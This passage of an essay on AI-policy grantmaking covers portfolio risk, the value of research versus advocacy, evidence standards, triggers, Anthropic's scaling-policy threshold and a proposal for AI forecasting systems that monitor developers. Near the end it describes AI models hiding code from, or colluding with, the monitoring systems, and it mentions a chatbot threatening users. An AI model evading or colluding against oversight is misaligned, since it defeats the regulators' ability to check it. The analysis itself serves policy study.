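A funder who cares only about the average number of successes can ignore this correlation between grants. It matters when one success would be enough, for example if the five grants are different routes to the same reporting rule. It also matters when total failure would be much more than twice as bad as partial failure. Shrinking each grant's estimate separately won't reveal the problem, because the same mistaken belief about Congress inflates all five.

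A funder can check how varied a portfolio is by listing the assumptions each grant depends on, then adding up the dollars that depend on each assumption. A $10 million portfolio might contain $4 million for a federal campaign, $2 million to advise a federal testing office, $3 million for emergency security work in case powerful AI arrives within three years, and $1 million to draft state laws. Although these grants fund different kinds of work, $6 million depends on federal cooperation. Moving $2 million from the federal campaign to drafting state laws would reduce the amount that depends on one election.

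Funders should handle uncertainty about timelines the same way. Coefficient Giving has one team planning for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across timelines. This is better than asking every team to assume a middle date, which could leave the portfolio badly suited to both an early arrival and a late one.

Unrestricted grants are another hedge, because they let a group change its plans when a government changes. The European AI & Society Fund reports in *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* that such grants let organisations adjust to geopolitical shifts, and its *Strategy 2026-2030* combines them with targeted grants. Coefficient Giving set a higher bar for unrestricted support in its AI governance call, because such support is harder to assess. Both positions are reasonable, because flexibility is most valuable when the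 funder already trusts the group's judgement.

### Grants that cancel each other out

Diversifying makes less sense when a funder is unsure whether a policy helps or harms. Suppose a funder gives a licensing law a 60% chance of being worth 10 units and a 40% chance of being worth −10. A campaign certain to get the law passed is worth 2 units on average (6 − 4). If the funder also paid for an equally effective campaign against the law, the two grants would cancel out, and the funder would have spent money on both without changing the law's chances.

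Few funders would deliberately pay for campaigns that oppose each other, but separate worldview budgets and the S-process both allow it, because nobody has to reconcile Ana's 9 with Ben's −6. If people with different worldviews are funding opposed campaigns, both sides would do better by agreeing to spend the money elsewhere. Mowshowitz, in *The Big Nonprofits Post*, tells donors to rely on their own view of what works, especially in AI policy advocacy. This keeps each donor consistent, but two donors' grants can still cancel each other out.

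Research on both sides of a question doesn't cancel out in this way. If one team looks for evidence that companies would hide incidents and another for evidence that they wouldn't, legislators learn more from both than from either alone. Drafting a bill also keeps options open, since a legislature can wait to pass it until it knows more. But a finished bill is easier to pass in a hurry, so a funder who thinks licensing is probably harmful shouldn't pay to draft a licensing bill.

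### When to pay for analysis instead of advocacy

In the earlier example, the reporting campaign was worth about $1.5 million a year if companies would keep monitoring their systems, but did about $1.7 million of harm a year if lawyers would discourage monitoring. If the foundation thinks there is a 60% chance that companies would keep monitoring, the campaign is worth about $220,000 a year on average, before subtracting the cost of the grant (0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 1.7 = 0.22, in millions of dollars).

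A study that settled the question would let the foundation fund the campaign only if the optimists were right. The average value would rise to 0.6 × 1.5, or $900,000 a year, so the study would be worth up to $680,000 for each year that the law's effects last. A study that gives the right answer 80% of the time would be worth about $364,000:

- The study correctly supports the campaign: 0.6 × 0.8 × $1.5 million = $720,000.
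- The study wrongly supports it: 0.4 × 0.2 × $1.7 million = $136,000 of harm.
- The difference is $584,000, compared with $220,000 without the study.

The study is worth far less if the harm is small. If the harm were $100,000 a year instead of $1.7 million, even a perfect study would add only $40,000, and the foundation should fund the campaign without it. A study is worth nothing to this decision if the vote comes before the results, or if the foundation would back the campaign whatever the study found. Coefficient Giving used a similar test for research proposals, asking whether any of the most plausible results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy.

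Some critics think AI safety funders pay for too much research that would fail this test. In 2025 they estimated that US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and argued that a dozen good proposals already existed but had nobody to draft them or press legislators to adopt them. They suspect that grantmakers, who have often been researchers themselves, favour work they know how to judge. They also complain that funders don't publish scores or give useful explanations when they reject campaigns, so nobody can check the decisions for bias. Some of these critics ran groups that the funders turned down, so they know the process from the inside but also have a grievance.

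*Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), by an individual donor, also favors advocacy, especially for regulation that would slow AI development, because alignment research may not succeed before superintelligent AI arrives. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) keeps roughly the same priorities. But the argument for advocacy compares lobbying with technical research, so it doesn't show that lobbying is better than research on which laws to lobby for.

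The funders' documents partly support the critics. Most subjects in Coefficient Giving's AI governance call were kinds of research and policy development, and the funder judged applications "holistically" against six published considerations without weights. Lobbying money is also scarcer, because US tax law treats gifts to lobbying groups less favourably. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and $516,000 for Encode, both of which campaign for AI laws. MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* programme also funds the implementation of policy as well as research.

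Coefficient has also changed its approach since its call closed, moving staff from assessing applications to looking for gaps and hiring Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. In May 2026 it wanted founders for projects including some that would both build and advocate better ways to monitor AI models or verify agreements.

A funder can't tell from a ratio of three researchers to one advocate whether the next dollar should go to research or advocacy. Another campaigner could help if a good bill lacks a sponsor, but could do harm if nobody yet knows whether the bill would backfire. To check whether it favours research, a foundation can take the weakest research grant it funded last year and the strongest campaign it rejected, and ask someone outside the team to estimate the value of each, applying the same shrinkage to both. If the campaign is rated more valuable year after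 year, the foundation should move money towards advocacy. Publishing scores would make funders' choices easier to check, but grantees might then try to raise their scores by, for instance, booking pointless meetings with congressional staff.

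## Decide when to act and what would change the decision

A foundation or legislature that has found a promising policy can adopt it now, wait for better evidence or take a small step first. The choice depends partly on how much evidence a government should have before it restricts anyone, and researchers who agree on much else in AI policy disagree about that.

### How much evidence action needs

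Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on forecasts of human extinction from AI. They start from a principle of liberal democracy, that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a probability must therefore be able to justify it, and they know of only three ways to do so:

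- **Past cases.** Insurers have these for car crashes, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI.
- **Theory.** Physicists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics.
- **The forecaster's record.** A good record on ordinary events doesn't show that someone is right about very rare ones.

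A thought experiment supports the last point. One forecaster always states the true probability, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million danger. An evaluator would need roughly a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or a hundred million with a logarithmic rule, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones. They also support policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do good even if the risk is negligible, but they reject restrictions on AI development.

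A reader of the essay asked whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that prediction isn't supported by past cases, theory or a track record either. The reader also wanted policies that would help if the risk turned out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. This is a good answer to a proposal to ban open models, but a weak one to a proposal that companies file a report.

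As in the earlier choice between reporting and licensing, the unreliability of a forecast matters only if the decision changes within the forecast's range. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. All of them should support a measure that is worthwhile at any risk above 0.01%. If the measure is worthwhile only above 5%, their forecasts don't settle whether to adopt it.

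*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding strong evidence before acting can prevent governments from ever getting it. The paper argues that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure, and many of them have taken money from the companies that regulation would affect. A clean record can also mislead, since the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the fatal one. Industries can also call for more research to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did.

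Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. Incident reporting is one of the 15 process measures they recommend. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared, only the EU had enacted it as of February 2025.

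They may underestimate the harm process rules could do. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork from a model register "practically negligible", but the reporting law could do more damage than that. They quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a design flaw may one day help an opponent win a lawsuit, and conclude that governments must require documentation. Even with that requirement, company lawyers could discourage engineers from looking for incidents, as four of the foundation's ten invented experts feared.

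A group led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford takes a middle position. In 2024 it wrote that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues replied that the group's milestones were too vague for anyone to know when they had been met, and that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group made more specific proposals that governments encourage testing before release, make companies disclose their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers. They also acknowledged that companies had used calls for evidence to justify inaction. Their approach works less well when the first clear evidence of a danger is a catastrophe.

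The three positions overlap, and Narayanan belongs to Bommasani's group. People who hold any of these positions could support incident reporting, which produces evidence, restricts little and could be useful even if AI poses no threat of extinction. They disagree about licensing because it is a burdensome restriction whose main benefit depends on disputed predictions about the future.

### What waiting is worth

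Suppose, using invented numbers, that a licensing law passed now is worth 10 if AI progress takes off and −1 if it doesn't, and that take-off has a 20% chance. The law's expected value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2. A legislature could instead wait for a clear signal of take-off and license only then. That avoids the loss in the other 80% of cases, but the law starts late. If late licensing is worth L, waiting is worth 0.2 × L, which is better than passing the law now only if L is more than 6.

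The table assumes that late licensing is worth 8, so waiting starts out ahead. Small changes can reverse this.

| Changed assumption | License now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.6 | Wait |
| The signal misses 30% of take-offs and gives a false alarm in 10% of other cases | 1.2 | 1.04 | License now |
| After the signal, the legislature manages to pass the law only 70% of the time | 1.2 | 1.12 | License now |
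| The legislature can repeal an unnecessary law early, so it costs 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.6 | License now |
| An unnecessary law is hard to repeal and costs 2.5 | 0 | 1.6 | Wait |

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, notes that a delayed decision counts as an option only if the right to act later is credible. People who advise waiting often assume that the legislature will have that right, but a legislature with no draft bill and no technical staff has a weak claim to it. If preparation raised its chance of passing the law in time from 70% to 100%, it would be worth 0.48 units (1.6 − 1.12).

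How easily a law can be repealed matters just as much. A licensing office acquires staff and a budget, and companies that already hold licences may defend a system that keeps out competitors. An official who expects this should count the harm a mistaken law could do beyond its first year. But take-off may also be impossible to reverse, so the difficulty of repealing a law doesn't show that going without one is safer.

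A reporting law can make waiting more valuable. If incident reports revealed a take-off earlier, so that late licensing was worth 9 units instead of 8, they would add 0.2 units to the value of waiting, in addition to the benefit of any accidents they prevented. This calculation quantifies the argument by Casper and colleagues that ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules.

Some facts about a technology emerge only when people use it, however long a regulator waits. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology, which may prove beneficial or dangerous, and cannot later scale it back. The firm and the regulator learn both from wider use and from the passage of time. Wider use risks an irreversible mistake, while waiting delays the benefits. The firm may care too little about harm to others, or gain more than its share from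 success.

They prove that an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on scale that the regulator moves as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case guarantee. The firm may stay below the cap. If it does so despite being keener than society to take the risk, it has probably learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping, and society does at least as well. Among policies with that guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is also the only one the regulator would always have reason to keep following, provided the number of technology levels is finite.

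The proof covers one firm and a regulator that can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap. Several firms in rival countries would be harder to control, and there is no agreed measure of the "scale" of AI. Still, a legislator can use the idea without the mathematics. A licence could allow release to a thousand users, then to a million, with each step depending on the results of the previous one.

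### Choose indicators that could change the decision

A legislature that waits to act has to know which events would change its decision. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the project mentioned earlier, in which the Forecasting Research Institute looked for informative questions about AI risk and produced 75. Interviewers asked each expert for events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change the expert's estimate of extinction risk. Superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened and if it didn't.

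The *value of information* of a question is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate. A question about an event that would greatly change the estimate but will almost certainly not happen therefore gets a low score. The researchers express the score as a percentage of the highest possible value.

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response, by 2050? | 6.3% |
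| Will AI systems shut many people out of their assets, elections, housing or the like by 2030? | 3.6% |
| How much revenue will deep learning bring in by 2030? | 1.7% |
| Will machines reach parity with human intelligence? (a popular question on a forecasting platform) | 0.14% |

The most informative question would make a poor trigger for action, because many people would have died before anyone acted on the answer. Revenue is less informative, but new figures come out every quarter. The choice of forecasters also matters, since superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about whether developers could make AI systems follow human intentions. McCaslin and colleagues treat that difference as weak evidence because they had only eight superforecasters. They also found the method laborious and suggest writing only one or two questions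 per interview in future.

A funder or legislator should go one step further and ask whether an answer would change what they do. In the earlier comparison of policies, licensing overtook reporting once the chance of take-off passed one-third. Suppose an official now puts that chance at 20% and can pay to track one of two indicators:

- A benchmark result has a 50% chance of raising the estimate to 30%, and otherwise lowers it to 10%.
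- A test of whether AI can run a research project alone has a 10% chance of raising the estimate to 65%, and otherwise lowers it to 15%.

The benchmark moves the official's estimate by 10 points on average, compared with 9 for the research test, but it is worth nothing to this decision because no result would take the estimate past the one-third threshold for licensing. The research test would lead the official to choose licensing one time in ten. With the earlier payoffs, and if there were still time to get the full benefit, switching to licensing in those cases would gain 2.85 units, so the test is worth about 0.29 units.

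The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration shows why waiting for agreement on the risk itself is a bad plan. For eight weeks in spring 2023, 11 AI-risk sceptics and 11 people concerned about the risk read background material, debated and searched for events that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing public and political attention to AI risk.

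The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. Events before 2030 wouldn't close much of it either. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI systems could survive on their own outside a controlled environment. They expected the answer to reduce a gap of 22.7 points to about 21.5.

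The groups' forecasts were much closer over longer horizons and for a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. People who will never agree on a probability may therefore agree on what should trigger a policy, or on adopting one without waiting for a trigger.

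### Triggers, staged duties and sunset clauses

A *trigger* is an observation or forecast, named in advance, that starts, stops or changes a policy. To be usable, it needs a measure, a level, someone to measure it, a deadline for the response and a default if nobody does the measuring. "We will act if AI becomes dangerous" has none of these. Precise wording can fail too. For example, the government's order against two Anthropic models didn't count under a forecasting question on release restrictions.

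Mengesha points out that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. Uncertainty about where the danger begins can also destroy cooperation. In experiments where a group must contribute money to prevent a shared disaster, contributions collapse when the players don't know how much is enough, even though they all want to prevent the disaster. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans for particular scenarios, including the threshold, the response and the resources set aside for it. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act.

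Legislators can build similar flexibility into a law. With *staged duties*, companies start with light obligations and take on heavier ones on fixed dates or when a set condition is met. Under the EU's AI Act, bans on certain uses began to apply in February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the next large stage, which covers high-risk systems. Such delays can favor companies that wait, because those that prepared early have already spent money that others might avoid spending.

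A *sunset clause* ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then have to win a second vote to keep the law, so opponents don't have to win a repeal to end it. This would reduce the harm from a mistaken licensing law, and in the table above a fall from 1 to 0.3 was enough to favour licensing now. But renewal can become routine. The US Congress set an expiry date for 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It repeatedly extended the other two until they lapsed in 2020. A sunset clause is more useful if the law also funds an evaluation that arrives a few months before the vote.

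If the danger is growing, a sunset clause could end a reporting law too early. A law that expires after three uneventful years might lapse just as models become capable enough to make it necessary. Legislators could let the filing deadlines and forms expire but keep the basic duty to report, or make expiry depend on the evaluation.

### The record of if-then commitments

In an *if-then commitment*, a developer or government promises to put specified safeguards in place if an AI model shows a certain capability. People who disagree about when the capability will arrive can still agree on the promise. Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. These frameworks also became a basis for regulation, including in California.

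Some of the commitments led to action. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only with the required safeguards in place. That month, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had passed a threshold concerning dangerous weapons. The policy allowed lighter safeguards only if a model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, so doubt was enough to require the stricter ones.

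The promises have also changed. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a revised policy, saying that more than two years of experience had shown both benefits and shortcomings. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), begins with recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors.

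Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so it didn't break a legal promise. But a company is most likely to want a revision when the condition in an if-then commitment is nearly met and the required action would be burdensome. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow in practice. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

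That record supports using company commitments to work out which tests and safeguards are practical. It gives much less reason to expect a company to stop alone while its rivals continue. For companies to stop, a government would have to bind all of them, or they would have to make enforceable promises to one another.

### Observed and expected triggers

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for progress accelerated by AI. In July 2026, the threshold was a doubling of the rate of progress, with AI's contribution to research plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the speed-up. The trend also had to seem likely to produce still greater acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that it is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" such a doubling.

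For several months, informed people interpreted the evidence differently. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, the outside evaluator, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

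On 6 November, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, from METR's wider assessment, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Four days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models.

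The case for an expected trigger is that observations arrive late. Suppose the pace of AI progress doubles, but benchmark results take six months to show it. By then, AI has advanced as much as it used to in a year. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

Outsiders can check an observed trigger more easily than a forecast one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models. The filing omits which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, and when. A company could therefore declare a forecast trigger met, or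 not met, without giving outsiders a way to challenge it.

Whether Anthropic had met the threshold mattered less than the debate might suggest. When Anthropic meets it, the company's policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to look for security threats, ambitious security research and further risk reports, but it doesn't require a pause. Anthropic's six-week training delay, announced later in November, was a separate decision with a small estimated effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

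A regulator could tie some duties to a forecast and others to an observed result. A company that expects a doubling would have to keep better records and admit an outside evaluator, which is a small burden if the forecast proves wrong. Heavier duties would begin once the evaluator observed the doubling. To avoid disputes over whether a factor of 1.97 counts as a doubling, the duties could increase gradually from a factor of 1.5.

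### Regulating on forecast probabilities

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, would make the expected trigger a matter of law. The June 2026 proposal objects that triggers based on demonstrated capabilities may come after a dangerous transition. It would work in these steps:

1. A government agency, or a body working for it, builds several forecasting systems from frontier AI models.
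2. The systems get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer.
3. Each system forecasts the chance of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer's current plans go ahead.
4. If the probability passes a set level, regulators intervene, most naturally by pausing further development of frontier models while people carry out an audit.
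5. Development resumes when the forecast risk of resuming has stayed lower for a fixed period.

The forecasts would be as precise as a market contract. One example is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI publicly releases a future model without enhanced safeguards by June 2028. Access to the model must be a substantial cause of the incident.

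Abaluck wants the AI systems to match or beat good human forecasters before anyone relies on them. The systems would first forecast more frequent events, such as model release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. With inside information, they could be better informed than any outsider. In mid-2026, Abaluck found that the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than proven superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute has since reported that AI forecasters have probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark.

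Developers would have strong reasons to game the forecasts. They could move sensitive work to places the systems can't access, or write reassuring research notes for them to process. They could also promise safeguards while the forecast is being made and weaken them after release. Abaluck suggests audits of whether the records are complete, along with fines, loss of the right to train models and criminal penalties for concealment.

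AI models could also hide code from the forecasting systems or collude with them. Abaluck proposes using systems of different origins, hiding from developers which ones are in use, and setting off an alert if any communication is detected. But only a few companies make the frontier models these systems would be built on, so a model might judge its own developer or share a blind spot with the model it is judging.

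Even if everyone behaved honestly, a pause would prevent the condition attached to the forecast from being met, so nobody could learn whether the disaster would have happened. The high forecasts that cause pauses would hardly ever be scored, and a good record on model release dates is weak evidence that those forecasts are right. In Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment, regulators pause development at a 1% risk. A forecasting system that never gives less than 1% would then stop development permanently, and no feasible number of test questions would reveal the fault.

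Watching more probabilities also produces more false alarms. Five kinds of disaster, four time horizons and five developers give 100 probabilities to watch. If each has a 1% chance of crossing its limit by mistake in a given month, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Requiring several systems to agree for two weeks would reduce false alarms, but it would also slow the response.

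Abaluck leaves open how to combine the risks and what level should cause a pause. One option is to use the largest risk, but that can understate the chance that at least one happens. For three independent risks of 4%, that chance is 11.5%. A 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly be too high, but Abaluck leaves lower levels to a separate analysis. Abaluck also accepts that a conditional forecast can show that some action is needed without showing which action would help.

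These problems are serious mainly because the proposed response is a pause. A forecast that led to an inspection within a week would need much less evidence, and regulators could compare it with the inspectors' findings. They could use the systems to trigger inspections for a year or two before attaching heavier consequences.

### A one-page decision record

The foundation can now decide about the reporting campaign. A decision record, written before the outcome is known, states the choice and what would reverse it, so the people who write it can't quietly change their reasons later. The entries below are invented and use the earlier estimates.

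| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Pay $600,000 in two halves to a campaign for an incident-reporting law with a minimum standard of monitoring. Pay $100,000 for a study of how companies behaved after earlier disclosure laws. Don't fund a campaign for licensing yet. |
| Main reason | If the standard prevents the backfire, the campaign is worth about $1.8 million a year, or $1.3 million after the expected public cost of running the office. Without the standard, the public cost exceeds the expected benefit. |
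| Confidence | 50% that the bill passes without the grant and 55% with it. If it passes with the standard, it is likely (60%) to work, on weak evidence. The chance that it does more harm than good is 5%, or 15% without the standard. |
| Main dissent | Four of ten experts expect company lawyers to discourage monitoring. They doubt that a legal standard would fully prevent this. |
| Trigger to stop | Legislators remove the standard, unless the study has found that companies keep monitoring without one. Payments also stop if another funder covers the whole campaign. |
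| Trigger after enactment | If at least three of the ten largest developers have fewer people looking for incidents after a year, pay for work on amending the law. |
| Trigger to reconsider licensing | The foundation's forecasting panel, asked every three months, puts the chance of take-off above one-third, or a legislature schedules a vote on a licensing bill. |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, before the second payment, and within 30 days of any trigger. If no review takes place, the second payment lapses. |
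| Who may reverse it | The programme director can stop payments alone. Only the grants committee can restart them or change a trigger, and it must record its reasons. Someone from another programme checks the triggers every month. |

If legislators remove the standard and the study shows that companies would keep monitoring anyway, the campaign is still worth about $1 million a year after public costs ($1.5 million − $500,000). If the study shows that they wouldn't, the foundation should stop campaigning. The foundation therefore needs the results before the bill's committee stage.

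One person can stop the grant but not restart it, because stopping by mistake does less harm than continuing by mistake. An unnecessary stop may lose the campaign a few weeks, but continuing to campaign for a bill that has become harmful could help pass a law that lasts for years. For a grant to fix a security flaw that attackers are already using, the foundation might instead let one person approve the money and require a committee to block it.

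The committee may have good reasons to change a trigger, such as when developers stop publishing how many people look for incidents. It should keep the old wording next to the new, and record the date and what it knew at the time. A later reviewer can then tell whether the committee changed the trigger because it had stopped working or because the grant was about to fail it.
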